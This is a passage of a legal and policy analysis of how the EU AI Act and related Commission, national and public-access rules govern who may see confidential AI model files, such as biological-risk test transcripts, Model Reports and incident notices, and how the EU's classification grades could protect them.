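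Only three panel members read documents requested under Article 15. This limit is important, and it is the usual reply to the objection, but it covers only part of the system. It applies to each task separately, so a second task involving the same model could bring in three other members. It also does not cover Model Reports that the AI Office shares for advice, or the staff of a testing company.

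Requiring security clearance would solve less than it seems to. A security check can reveal that an expert has large debts or a suspicious relationship with a foreign government, but not whether she updates her computer or keeps copies of files she no longer needs. A biosecurity specialist probably knows enough about pathogens that most transcripts would teach her little, so the main danger is that someone steals the files from her. Requiring clearance could also exclude some of the panel's few biosecurity specialists.

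The objection is stronger against the equipment than against the people. The AI Office can fix this under the present rules, because it decides what counts as "secure means". It could require a rapporteur to read biological transcripts on a Commission computer in Brussels, where she can't copy them. The Commission already reimburses members' travel, and reading a few dozen samples need not take more than a day or two.

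An evaluator can't work like that if she has to run thousands of questions over several weeks. The Commission could use its decision on access to keep the model and its answers on the company's servers or its own, so that she takes away only her conclusions and scores. Using the company's servers would conflict somewhat with the Commission's wish to hide the test questions from the company. The Commission's own servers would protect the questions better, but they would be expensive, particularly if the company had to hand over the weights of its most capable model.

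## National authorities and the AI Board

National authorities do not receive a model's file by default. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, and requires it to entrust that work to the AI Office. The Spanish market surveillance authority, for example, can't order OpenAI to hand over a Model Report. Signatories of the Code of Practice have promised their reports only to the AI Office.

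A national authority can ask the Commission to use its powers over a provider if this is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own tasks. But Article 88, in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, does not give the authority a right to see what the Commission finds. For that, the authority has to rely on other provisions, several of which concern AI systems rather than models. Those provisions still matter because a chatbot is an AI system and can give the same dangerous answer as the model it runs on.

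### Incident notices

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to send incident notices to national authorities "as appropriate". The Act does not specify when that is or which authority should get the notice. The obvious choice is the authority in the country where the harm happened. If someone in Lyon poisoned a neighbour with a model's help, the company would presumably notify the French authority. If people fell ill in five countries, it might notify the authorities in all five.

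Article 55 does not provide for a shorter version of the report for national authorities. A cautious company would send the national authority only the first notice, and send the later analysis, including the model's answers and the failed safeguards, only to the AI Office. The Act neither requires nor forbids this.

Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. That authority must immediately notify the Commission. Under the European Union's 2026 amending regulation, providers of most high-risk systems whose developer also made the underlying model now report to the AI Office instead. The Office must promptly send "the relevant information" to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is located.

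This can send the information to the wrong national authority. If such a system caused a death in Poland and the provider's representative was in Dublin, the Office would have to inform the Irish authority, but the new paragraph does not expressly require it to inform the Polish one. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish authority may receive more of this material than any other.

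### Information for a national investigation

Article 75(3) gives national authorities their clearest right to information about a model. It applies when an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model inside, despite having made "all appropriate efforts" to get it. The authority then sends the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office must reply without delay and within 30 days at most.

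The amendments did not change this time limit. Osborne Clarke's copy has the same wording as Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems*, which reproduces the original text.

The AI Office has to supply only what it considers relevant to whether the high-risk system complies with the Act. The EU's general rules on assistance between market surveillance authorities also apply, with the necessary changes, and allow an authority to refuse a request that the applicant has not properly substantiated. An official investigating whether a recruitment tool discriminates against women does not need the model's answers about viruses, so the Office could leave them out. A biological result would be relevant only in unusual cases, for instance if the high-risk system controlled equipment in a water treatment plant and its model could be prompted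 to contaminate the supply.

Authorities also probably cannot use this right yet. The amendments postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices. Before those dates, an authority would struggle to show that the system it is investigating is legally high-risk.

### Chatbots and other systems under the AI Office

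Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has also had exclusive competence over most AI systems that companies build on their own models. A national authority that suspects that one of these systems breaks the rules can ask the Office to look into it. It sends the request through its country's single point of contact, the market surveillance authority that each member state designates to deal with the Commission.

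The AI Office must reply within four months, either announcing that it will use its powers or explaining why it won't. If it goes ahead, it must periodically update the single point of contact on major developments and the outcome, "without disclosing any confidential information". Examples of major developments in the introductory text of the amending regulation include decisions to open proceedings, impose a fine or withdraw a system from the market. An official could follow a case about biological risk from these updates without learning anything that would help an attacker.

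Other paragraphs of the same amendments provide much weaker protection. Article 75a(7), which requires outside experts' findings to be shared with national authorities, contains no such restriction. The AI Office must also send a copy of each information request about a system to the authority of the country where the company or its representative is based. The copy shows what the Office suspects, though it does not include the company's reply. If an official's question described a working method for bypassing a chatbot's filters, the copy would include it.

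National officials can also see evidence directly. The AI Office may ask a national authority to inspect a company's premises on its behalf or, with the authority's agreement, appoint its experts to help with supervision. These officials might read or copy biological test results, depending on what the Office asked them to look for. The article doesn't require them to have security clearance, though their own country's law might.

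### Systems built by other companies

National authorities supervise most systems whose developer did not make the underlying model. Suppose a French start-up builds a laboratory assistant on an American company's model, and the French authority discovers that the assistant gives good advice on making a toxin. The Commission has exclusive powers over models, but the French authority already has the evidence because it made the discovery itself.

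If the assistant breaks the Act and the problem extends beyond France, the authority must tell the Commission and every other member state what its evaluation found. If the start-up then fails to fix the problem, the authority must restrict or withdraw the product and send a second notification with "all available details". An official who took that phrase literally might attach the transcripts, although the details the article lists, such as the product's origin and the risk involved, are harmless enough.

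If the assistant is not a high-risk system, few of the Act's requirements apply to it, so the authority could find a serious danger without finding a breach. This duty to notify everyone would then not arise.

### Help from the scientific panel

National authorities can call on members of the scientific panel to support their enforcement work. The 2026 amendments simplified the fees, so a member state may have to pay the experts the same rate as the Commission does.

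This does not entitle the authority to read documents that panel members have seen for the AI Office. A rapporteur who obtained transcripts for one task has promised to use them only for that task, but she can't forget what she read. If the French authority hired her to examine the laboratory assistant, she would know which questions the underlying model answers well, and her choice of tests might reveal that. The AI Office could avoid this by sending someone who has not read the model's file, but the panel has few biosecurity specialists.

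Using a panel member could also limit how many people see a national finding. She could judge the assistant's answers herself, which most of the authority's own staff could not do from the transcripts, and give the authority only her conclusion.

### Bodies that protect fundamental rights

Article 77 also gives a right of access to national bodies that enforce EU law on fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. The original article covered only the high-risk systems listed in one annex of the Act, but the amending regulation dropped that limit. A body can now request any information or documentation that the relevant market surveillance authority holds under the Act, if it needs it to fulfil its mandate. The authority must provide it without undue delay, obtaining it from the company first if necessary.

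An equality body has no obvious need for biological test results. But a data protection authority could reasonably want to read some flagged conversations if it were investigating how a company scans its users' conversations for signs of bioterrorism.

It is less clear whom the body would ask. The AI Office acts as a market surveillance authority for the large companies' chatbots, so the request could arguably go there. The amending regulation also preserves any power these bodies have under other laws to ask the company directly, and the AI Office might not be told of such a request.

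### What the AI Board learns

The AI Board has one representative from each of the 27 member states. It has no general right to read a company's file, but the AI Office must involve it at several points:

| Occasion | What the AI Office must do | What the Board would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The scientific panel issues a qualified alert | Inform the Board before the Commission uses its powers to follow it up | The model, the conclusion and the main reasons |
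| The Commission takes measures after an alert | Inform the Board of them | The type of measure and its purpose |
| The AI Office plans to evaluate a model | Consult the Board first | The suspected risk, and why an evaluation is necessary |
| The panel requests a company's documents | Report regularly on requests and decisions | The number of requests, their subjects and the outcomes |

The last column is a judgement about how much detail would be enough, because the law does not specify this for any of these occasions. An official could meet the duty to inform with a few sentences or with the whole alert.

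The AI Office will face some pressure to send the Board more detail. Under Article 66, the Board may give the Commission opinions on qualified alerts and receive the member states' own opinions on them. Representatives cannot form much of an opinion from only a model's name and the word "biology". They will also want to consult colleagues at home before speaking for their governments, so a document that the AI Office sends to 27 people may reach several times as many.

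### The Board's rules on confidentiality

The *Rules of Procedure of the European Artificial Intelligence Board* (2024) repeat the duty of confidentiality in Article 78. They forbid members, national authorities, invited experts, observers and their staff to disclose information that they acquire or exchange in connection with meetings. The rules do not require security clearance or set any standard for storing documents.

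The AI Office normally sends members the documents for a meeting at least seven days in advance, or three in urgent cases. Under the rules, correspondence goes to whatever email address the member has provided. The AI Office should not use ordinary email for an alert about a pathogen, because it would be a serious weakness there, though it is fine for draft guidelines on transparency.

The AI Office may limit each country's delegation to two people for in-person meetings, or 54 people in total. For online and hybrid meetings the limit is four, or 108 in total, and the Office can admit more experts if a member gives good reasons. Online meetings can therefore be larger, even though they are harder to keep private.

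The European Data Protection Supervisor, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway also have permanent places as observers. Moldova has joined them, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*. Minutes published by the European Commission show that the secretariats of two European Parliament committees also asked for observer status.

The chair may exclude observers from all or part of a meeting, but only if members ask before they adopt the agenda. Observers then receive minutes that leave out the part they missed. The rules do not allow the chair to exclude member state delegates in the same way, or provide for a smaller group of representatives to hear the sensitive details on behalf of the rest.

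The Board could add one. It set up a sub-group to review its rules, but in November Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026* that the member states had failed to agree on changes in time for their next meeting. They disagreed mainly over who should chair the Board.

In the meantime, the AI Office drafts the agenda and prepares the papers, so it can keep technical details out of both. It can also show members a document in a room at the Commission, where in-person meetings normally take place, instead of emailing it.

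### How many national authorities there are

Every member state must have at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that certify high-risk products. The EU will therefore have at least 27 market surveillance authorities, but the real number will be much higher because the Act generally assigns AI in regulated products to the authorities that already supervise those products, AI in banking to financial supervisors, and some police and border systems to data protection authorities. Ireland alone named 15 competent authorities in September 2025.

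Member states had to publish contact details for their authorities by 2 August 2025, and many were late. In July 2026 the amending regulation still cited delays in setting up national authorities as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. It does not give a number or name the countries, so it is uncertain how many authorities were still missing in late 2026. The Commission has to publish a list of the single points of contact, which is the best guide to the current position. A listed authority may still lack enough staff or some of the powers it needs from the national parliament.

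In its letter *MS nominations for Phase III AI Board Subgroups*, the AI Office advised countries that had not finished designating authorities to nominate people from the prospective authorities. This lets those countries take part in the discussions, but the Office may then be sharing information with an organisation that has not yet set up its procedures for protecting it.

### The same document in Sweden, Germany and Ireland

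Once a document reaches a national authority, that country's laws on secrecy and public access largely determine what happens to it. Suppose the AI Office tells authorities in Stockholm, Bonn and Dublin, in a short memo with one transcript attached, that a named model gives useful help with enhancing a flu virus. A journalist hears about the memo and asks each authority for a copy.

Sweden's constitution gives anyone the right to see official documents held by public authorities, without giving a name or a reason. A document generally counts as official as soon as it arrives, even if nobody has read it. The authority must normally register it, though the public version of the register can leave out sensitive details. To refuse a request, the authority needs an exception in the Public Access to Information and Secrecy Act, and an EU confidentiality marking is not enough by itself.

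Several exceptions could apply. One protects information that Sweden received through EU cooperation, if disclosure would make it harder for Sweden to take part in that cooperation. Others protect national security and companies under supervision. The authority would very probably withhold the transcript, but it must release any parts of the memo that no exception covers. The journalist can challenge a refusal in court.

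The Swedish constitution also lets officials give journalists information for publication, sometimes including information they would otherwise have to keep secret. This freedom does not cover handing over secret documents or committing serious offences against national security. Whether an official may describe the memo's conclusion to a reporter could be less clear, depending on which secrecy rule applied.

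In Germany, the document would go to the Federal Network Agency, the government's choice as its main AI authority. The federal Freedom of Information Act gives everyone a right to official information, with broad exceptions for public security, international relations and information that another law requires the agency to keep secret. The agency may release trade secrets only with the owner's consent, even if disclosure would serve the public interest.

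The agency could also classify the memo under German rules, which would restrict who may read it and set how staff must store it. This would protect the transcript much better than Article 78 requires. The journalist's request would not automatically fail, because the Federal Administrative Court has held that a classification stamp is not enough and that the reasons for it must be sound, though in this case they probably would be.

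The journalist may face different access rules if the agency passes the memo to a state government. Germany's 16 states handle most policing and disaster response, and they have their own rules on access. Bavaria, for instance, has no general freedom of information act. Her chances of getting the memo could therefore depend on which German office she writes to.

Ireland's Freedom of Information Act of 2014 addresses the issue most directly, by requiring a public body to refuse access to a record if EU law prohibits disclosure. The Irish authority could therefore rely on Article 78 itself. It could also rely on exemptions for state security and for information received in confidence. In some cases it may refuse to confirm that the record exists, which would be useful if the memo's existence revealed which model was dangerous.

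But the Irish act covers the Data Protection Commission, one of the 15 authorities, only for records about its general administration. If the memo were in the commission's enforcement files, the journalist would have no right under the act to request it.

So all three countries would probably keep the transcript from her, but she might well get part of the memo in Sweden. An official who breaches secrecy normally faces up to one year in prison in Sweden, but can face up to five in Germany if the leak endangers important public interests.

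EU law reduces these differences somewhat. If a national authority receives a request for a document that originated with an EU institution, it must consult that institution unless it is clear whether the document can be released. This rule would cover the AI Office's memo but might not cover the transcript, which the company produced. The AI Office could require consultation about both in a cover letter, but a Swedish authority would still have to make its own decision under Swedish law.

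### Whether national authorities should see more

The most obvious reason to share biological findings with national authorities is that local services respond to emergencies. If a model has helped someone in France make a toxin, French police will search his flat and French hospitals will treat the victims. The AI Office has no emergency services, and it may not know which nearby laboratory can identify the substance.

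This is a good argument for warning the police and health services, but the AI Act mostly sends information to other bodies. Market surveillance authorities typically regulate products, telecommunications, finance or personal data. An official who usually checks toy safety can forward a warning, but that takes time and adds another reader. The EU already has an Early Warning and Response System through which health authorities and the Commission alert each other to serious cross-border threats, including biological ones. The Act does not connect incident notices to this system, but the Commission could do so without changing Article 78, which preserves existing rights and duties to issue warnings.

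Responders would also need fairly little of the file. A doctor needs to know the likely agent, the symptoms and the treatment, and the police need to know who the suspect is and what he may have made. Neither needs to know how he got past the model's safeguards.

A better argument for giving AI authorities more information is that somebody should check the Commission. It alone enforces the rules on models, and it also negotiates trade agreements with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. If the AI Office closed an alert about biological risk, a national government might reasonably want to know whether it did so because the evidence was weak or for political reasons. But Article 90 requires the Office to inform the Board only when the Commission is going to act on an alert, and doesn't require the Office to explain to anyone why it closed one.

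National authorities vary widely. Article 70 requires them to have an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, but sets no common standard. Their staff must have expertise in areas including AI, data protection, cybersecurity and health and safety risks, but the article doesn't list biosecurity. Member states must report to the Commission every two years on whether their authorities have enough money and staff. The Commission will therefore learn which authorities are weakest in some cases, but the article doesn't require the reports to cover how well authorities protect documents.

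Sending the same transcript to all 27 countries makes it only as safe as it is in the least secure of them, because a thief could steal it from a small, understaffed authority instead of the AI Office. Some countries could protect it better than the Office can, because they have intelligence services and laboratories used to handling secret work on pathogens. But those organisations are usually separate from the market surveillance authority, and the Act gives them no special access.

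A few national representatives with suitable expertise and clearance could check the Commission's work by reading the evidence on its premises and telling the others whether they agreed with the AI Office's decision. The Commission would then not need to send copies to all 27 member states. Governments would have to trust each other's experts, which they are sometimes reluctant to do. Smaller countries would gain the most, since few of them have enough biosecurity specialists to assess the transcripts on their own.

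## Disclosure to accused companies and to the public

People outside the authorities can also lawfully obtain confidential files. A company that faces a fine has a right to see the evidence against it, and any EU citizen can ask the Commission for a document it holds.

### How a fine proceeding works

Suppose the European Commission suspects that company A released a model without properly testing whether it could help someone enhance a virus. Under its procedural regulation, the Commission can request documents and test the model before opening proceedings. In urgent cases, it can also order interim measures, such as keeping the model off the market, if the evidence at first sight shows a breach.

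If the Commission opens proceedings and still thinks a fine may be justified, it sends company A its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence. It can ask for access to the file only at this stage. If the Commission drops the case earlier, company A has no right to see what the Commission collected.

No model provider is publicly known to have received preliminary findings from the Commission yet. Information requests like those of August 2026 come before formal proceedings, as Mondaq explains, so nobody can tell how the Commission will apply these rules.

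### What the company and its advisers may see

An accused company receives every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, but the Commission first redacts business secrets and other confidential information. The company's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, under terms of disclosure that the Commission sets in a decision.

The company must name these advisers in advance, and none of them may be its employees. They may not reveal the documents or their contents to anyone who has not signed the terms, including their own client. If an adviser takes a job with company A or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it, she must tell the Commission and assure it that she no longer has access to the documents.

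The regulation allows a "limited number" of advisers but gives no figure. Within a week of getting access, the advisers can ask the Commission to admit more people or to let the accused company have a redacted version of a document. The Commission may agree only in exceptional cases, when the company could not otherwise defend itself properly, but it can do so even if whoever submitted the document objects.

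For a biological file, the main weakness is security. The Commission must assess an appointed evaluator's security protocols before the work starts, but the regulation requires no such assessment of an accused company's technical expert, who may read the same transcripts. It also doesn't require a security clearance or set a penalty for breaking the terms. The Commission can make up for much of this because it decides how and for how long the advisers see the documents, and it can require them to read some or all of the file at its premises.

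### Why the file may contain new information

Company A already knows its own test results, but the file may also contain dangerous information it has not seen. An evaluator may have discovered a way around the model's safeguards that the company never found. The Commission may have asked company B how it tests for biological risk, in order to show that company A fell short, and the reply could include transcripts from company B's model. A developer that builds products on company A's model can also submit a complaint, perhaps with a dangerous conversation attached.

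Under the regulation, Company A's right of access doesn't cover the confidential information, correspondence or internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board, the Advisory Forum, the scientific panel or national authorities. So the company shouldn't be able to see a qualified alert or any emails in which officials discussed it. The Commission may still disclose whatever it needs to prove a breach.

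It is less clear whether an evaluator's report counts as an internal Commission document. Evaluators are not on the list, but the Commission could argue that their reports qualify because they work on its behalf. That argument would be awkward if the report were the main evidence for the fine. The Commission could sometimes avoid the problem by choosing its case carefully. For example, it would not need a transcript of what the model can do to prove that a company never ran a biological test.

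The rules also bar company A from using the documents outside the proceeding itself and related proceedings under the AI Act. If the file describes a weakness in the model's safeguards, the company's outside expert may not tell its engineers. Even if the company receives the document directly, on a strict reading it may not use the document to fix the weakness. The Commission should therefore tell the company about the weakness separately, as soon as the evaluator finds it. Otherwise the weakness could remain unfixed during the dispute over the fine.

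### Whether harm to the public counts

In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document, or part of one, even from the outside advisers. It must weigh the company's need for the full document against the only harm named in the test, which is the harm that disclosure would probably do to "the party that submitted" it.

This makes sense for trade secrets, because a leak harms the company that owns the secret. But suppose company B submitted a transcript in which its model correctly explains how to make a virus spread more easily. A leak might do company B very little harm and still help someone start an epidemic. On a literal reading, the Commission would have to weigh the small harm to company B against company A's right to defend itself, and company A would probably get the document.

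The Commission could try to broaden the test by counting the lawsuits and lost customers company B might face after an attack. That would work poorly for an evaluator's transcripts, since the evaluator has no model to sell and might lose nothing, and even worse for documents from company A.

A better argument starts from Article 78, whose protection of public security takes precedence over an implementing regulation. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also makes access to the file subject to "the legitimate interests of confidentiality", without limiting these to the submitter's interests. In the 2013 *Kadi* case, which concerned sanctions against a suspected supporter of terrorism, the Court of Justice accepted that security reasons can justify keeping evidence from the person concerned. But the authority must give the court its reasons, and the court can consider whether giving that person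 a summary would be enough.

Company A could reply that the Commission wrote this exception itself and should follow it as written. The outcome is uncertain, but the Commission could remove the doubt by adding harm to public security to the test.

Withholding the transcript completely would be unfair in some cases, though. If the Commission's case depends on the model having given correct advice about a virus, someone on the company's side must be able to check this. One virologist could do so at little risk by reading the transcript in a room in Brussels, without copying it. The Commission should need the exceptional power only when even this would be too dangerous.

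### When nobody marks a document as confidential

The Commission can require whoever wrote a document to identify the business secrets and other confidential information in it. It can also set a deadline for justifying each claim, supplying a redacted version and describing what the redactions cover. If the writer doesn't comply, the Commission "may consider" that the document contains nothing confidential. If it does so, company A's own staff can read the document without redactions.

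A company has a strong reason to mark its trade secrets but may have no commercial reason to mark a correct answer about a virus. It might also miss the deadline, or mark the source code and overlook the biology. The word "may" allows the Commission to protect an unmarked passage, so it should have someone with biological expertise check these documents whether or not the writer has marked them.

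The Commission can also reject a claim of confidentiality if it finds an overriding interest in disclosure. The person who made the claim then has one week to object. If they do, the Commission can still order disclosure, but it must give at least another week's notice. Nobody has the job of objecting on the public's behalf under this procedure.

### Requests under Regulation 1049/2001

Regulation 1049/2001 lets EU citizens, and people and companies based in the EU, request documents held by the EU institutions without giving a reason. The European Commission's (2024) detailed rules for its own documents require it to reply within 15 working days, or 30 if the request is complex. If the Commission refuses, the applicant can ask its Secretary-General to reconsider, and can then go to the EU's General Court or the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

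A document released to one applicant becomes available to everyone, and the Commission publishes it online. The Commission therefore can't use this procedure to give a transcript only to a trusted biologist who promises to keep it safe.

The regulation lists several grounds for refusal, of which these matter most for a Model Report or an incident notice:

| Ground for refusal | Can a public interest in disclosure override it? | How well it fits a biological transcript |
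|---|---|---|
| Public security | No | Well, if the transcript would help an attacker |
| Commercial interests | Yes | Poorly, if the answers come from published science |
| Inspections, investigations and audits | Yes | Well during an investigation, less certainly afterwards |

The public-security exception is the safest ground for withholding dangerous material. Once the Commission shows that disclosure would harm public security, it need not weigh that harm against the benefits of openness. In *Sison* (2007), the Court of Justice also gave institutions wide discretion in judging such harm. Even for a classified document, the Commission must justify a refusal under one of the regulation's exceptions.

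### The presumption that investigation files are secret

The Commission would probably start by invoking a general presumption of confidentiality. It normally has to examine each document and explain why releasing it would do harm, but the courts have let it rely on a presumption instead for certain kinds of file (EU Law Analysis, 2025). It relied on one to withhold documents about state aid for Irish forestry (European Commission, 2024).

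These presumptions rest partly on the idea that the public should not see more of a file than the companies in the case can. The new rules on access to AI Act files therefore help the Commission justify refusing public requests, since it would be strange to give a journalist a document that the accused provider can see only through outside advisers who have signed terms of disclosure.

The Commission's 2024 rules list the files it presumes to be secret. These include files from procedures under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms as gatekeepers to digital markets, and the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content and other risks on online platforms. The list does not name the AI Act, but it also includes "comparable administrative procedures", which would very likely cover proceedings to fine a model provider. It is less clear that this wording covers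 a Model Report when the Commission has not opened a case.

Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* objects that no court had approved a presumption for either of the digital laws when the Commission adopted this list. The campaign group also complains that applicants must argue against the secrecy of documents they have never seen. ClientEarth, an environmental law organisation, has challenged the new rules before the General Court.

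### What people have asked for so far

No request for a Model Report or an incident notice appears to be public. The requests made to the Commission about general-purpose AI concern how it drafted the rules. Carvalho asked the AI Office which civil society groups had helped write the Code of Practice. In *All responses to the consultation on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI*, Veale asked for every response to a public consultation. The website that hosts his request lists the outcome as unknown.

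The European Ombudsman has dealt with the AI Act, but not with a provider's file. She announced on 27 November that she had asked the Commission to make the development of technical standards for the Act more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her inquiry followed a complaint by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI standards process faces probe* (2025).

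The closest case to a Model Report concerns the social media platform X. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year and send the Commission a report. In September 2023, two weeks after X sent its first report, a journalist asked the Commission for a copy. The Commission refused that November, citing X's commercial interests. It later added that disclosure would harm its investigation of X, opened in December. It relied on a general presumption of such harm instead of assessing the report.

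The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) found on 7 May 2026 that the refusal was maladministration. Her office had inspected the report and recommended that the Commission assess it individually and release as much as possible. The Ombudsman cannot order disclosure, and the Commission did not accept the recommendation. By then X had published a redacted version, and the journalist was still trying to find out what had been redacted, more than two and a half years after his request.

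### The case for openness and the case for refusal

*X's DSA risk assessment*, a request published on AsktheEU, compares such reports to those of health inspectors in restaurants. People who use a product have a good reason to know whether an inspector found it dangerous. The Ombudsman similarly argued that information about risks helps people decide whether to use a service and informs the debate about whether to change the law. She rejected the Commission's claim that scrutinising X was a merely private interest.

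These reasons apply at least as strongly to AI models. The public also needs some way to check the Commission, which may have received a worrying report and done nothing about it.

The comparison with restaurant hygiene reports does not hold for part of a biological file, because that part could teach readers how to cause harm. The law differs too. The Ombudsman relied heavily on the fact that platforms must eventually publish their risk reports, so X could not expect the whole report to stay secret. The AI Act has no such requirement for Model Reports, and the Code of Practice requires published summaries only in some cases. A court could therefore accept a presumption of secrecy for Model Reports even if it agreed with the Ombudsman about X.

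The Commission also argued that disclosure would undermine its dialogue with platforms. The Ombudsman replied that platforms are legally obliged to cooperate and risk fines if they don't. This argument is weaker for Model Reports, since a company that feared publication could leave the Code and send the AI Office less detail.

Still, the presumption is a crude way to protect biological findings, because it covers harmless and dangerous documents alike. For example, the Commission would not disclose the date of OpenAI's report about the German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* treats that date as the most important question in the case. A journalist could request the acknowledgement of receipt, which would show the date without helping an attacker, but the Commission could refuse the request under a presumption covering the whole file.

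An individual assessment would produce better results. The Commission would almost certainly refuse, on grounds of public security, to release a Model Report's transcripts and descriptions of safeguard weaknesses. It would struggle to justify withholding the company's conclusion about biological risk, especially if the company had already published it in a system card. The Commission would need to take more care with the scores, especially any breakdown by task.

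Such an assessment requires more people to read the file, a drawback its supporters tend to overlook. Even a request with no chance of success can have this effect. When an applicant asks for a second review, the department that refused must send the Secretariat-General the original version of each document it withheld, and the Commission's Legal Service must agree to the final decision. If the applicant complains, the Ombudsman's staff may inspect the document too. Under the Commission's rules, officials need the right security authorisation to handle a request only if the document is classified, and a Model Report normally isn't.

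The AI Office could reduce this risk by storing the biological samples separately from the rest of the Model Report. Officials could then handle a request for the main report without opening the samples. If someone also requested the samples, the Office could have a biologist write a short note explaining why releasing them would endanger public security, and ask the officials reviewing the refusal to read the originals on its premises.

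## How other sensitive information has been protected

The AI Office can draw on existing ways of protecting the dangerous part of a company's file. The Commission has security rules for sensitive documents, and other bodies have had to protect vaccine files, unpatched software flaws and hazardous research data.

### The Commission's marking for sensitive documents

The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2015/443* (2015) defines sensitive non-classified information to include anything covered by professional secrecy or by the exceptions in the public-access regulation, such as the one for public security. A transcript from a biological test therefore belongs in this category as soon as it reaches the AI Office, whether or not anyone marks it.

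The Commission may release such information only to people who need to know it. This is an improvement on Article 78, which has no such rule. An official who works on copyright, for example, should not be able to open the transcript. The rule also covers staff of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, which runs the scientific panel's secretariat with the AI Office under the Commission's panel regulation.

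Where needed to protect confidentiality, the Commission also adds a marking, along with handling instructions that its director-general for human resources and security must approve. The AI Office could therefore mark biological transcripts without a change in the law. The instructions might forbid readers to forward a transcript or open it on anything but a Commission computer.

The decision also gives the Commission a way to vet outside experts. Specially mandated security staff may run background checks on anyone with access to information the Commission handles, to see whether giving them access would be a threat. The staff can use any source of information available to the Commission. These checks are less thorough than a national security clearance, but they do not depend on a member state vetting its own national, so the Commission could use them for the panel's Australian and Canadian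 biosecurity specialists.

A marking does not require anyone to store the document in a safe or keep a numbered list of copies. It is also harder to enforce against national officials, who are bound mainly by their own country's law.

### The four security grades

Classified information has stricter rules. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2015/444* (2015) sets four grades, according to the harm a leak could do to the EU or a member state:

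| Grade | Harm a leak could do | Clearance needed | Normal storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Top Secret | Exceptionally grave harm to essential interests | Yes | A secured area with guards or an alarm |
| EU Secret | Serious harm to essential interests | Yes | A safe or strong room in a secured area |
| EU Confidential | Harm to essential interests | Yes | A safe or strong room in a secured area |
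| EU Restricted | A disadvantage to their interests | No | Locked office furniture |

To clear an official, the Commission's security authority asks her member state of nationality to investigate her loyalty, trustworthiness and reliability. If the investigation finds nothing adverse, the Commission can authorise her for up to five years to read the documents she needs for her work. In exceptional cases it can grant up to six months' access after preliminary checks, though not to Top Secret documents.

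The *originator* is the body under whose authority the information was created or brought into the EU's institutions. It chooses the grade and the first recipients. Nobody may lower or remove the grade without the originator's written consent, and the Commission needs the same consent before it passes another originator's document to a country outside the EU.

### Whether the AI Office could classify a company's findings

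Only EU bodies, states and international organisations can be originators, so a company such as OpenAI could not send the AI Office a transcript that it had graded EU Secret itself.

The AI Office can certainly classify what its own officials write, such as an assessment of how a model helped with a virus. Its power to classify the Model Report the company sent is less certain. Under the decision, Commission departments classify the information they create, and the company created the report. But the definition of an originator also covers a body under whose authority information enters the EU's institutions, and the AI Office receives the report under its own legal powers. That is probably enough for the Office to classify its copy. If a lawyer disagreed, officials could move the dangerous passages into a classified assessment of their own and delete the original.

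The harm test should not prevent classification. Information qualifies as EU Secret if its disclosure could seriously harm a member state's essential interests. Disclosing a working method for bypassing the safeguards of a public model that gives correct advice on enhancing a virus could do that. The bare conclusion that the model gives some help probably needs no classification.

Under the decision, parts of one document can have different grades, and the author should arrange them so that readers can detach the most sensitive ones. A collection can also warrant a higher grade than anything in it. That seems right for the AI Office, because a thief who took the biological annexes from every leading company could pick the model that was most useful and easiest to manipulate.

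The originator can also set a date or event after which the classification is lowered or removed. For information about a weakness in a model's safeguards, that could be when the weakness is fixed. A correct answer about a virus would need to stay classified for longer.

Classification would not bind the company, whose employees could keep reading their own copy on ordinary laptops. It would also begin only after the document had arrived, because the Commission has approved EU SEND only for non-classified material. If the Commission's copy leaked, the rules would require it to inform the originator, which would be the Commission itself, so the company would have no right under the decision to hear about the leak. The AI Office ought to tell the company immediately, however, so that the company could repair the weakness.

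### What a grade would change for readers

The EU Restricted grade would suit much of the panel's work. Panel members already have to follow the rules for classified documents, and they need no security clearance at this grade. To read a document, a member would have to have a need to know, receive a security briefing and acknowledge her responsibilities in writing. She could read it away from official premises if she took prescribed precautions. This is convenient for a professor, but the grade alone would not keep transcripts off university premises.

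The panel could hardly work as it does now if the information it handles were classified EU Confidential. Its members would need clearance, the Commission would have to register each document when it arrived or left, and meeting organisers would have to turn away anyone who could not prove they had clearance. If the evidence for a qualified alert were classified at this level, most of the members voting on it might have to rely on a summary.

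The change would be as large for contractors. Under a classified contract, the Commission counts as the originator of whatever a contractor creates, so it could clearly classify the threat models that FAR.AI's group is writing. A national security authority would first have to certify that a contractor could protect Confidential or Secret documents at its facilities, but no certificate is needed for Restricted ones. It is unclear whether any part of the biological testing contract is a classified contract.

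National authorities would gain a common minimum standard, which Article 78 doesn't set. The Commission may release classified information to a member state only if that state protects it like its own information of the equivalent grade. A small authority with no cleared staff and no secure room could not receive a transcript classified Confidential. Some governments would resent that, but they could nominate a better-equipped body to read it instead.

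The Commission could classify biological findings to give them roughly the protection that Article 78(3) gives police documentation, but work would be slower and fewer experts would be available. The AI Office should keep the higher classification grades for a small annex and use a marking, or EU Restricted, for the rest of the biological material.

### The stalled proposal for common rules

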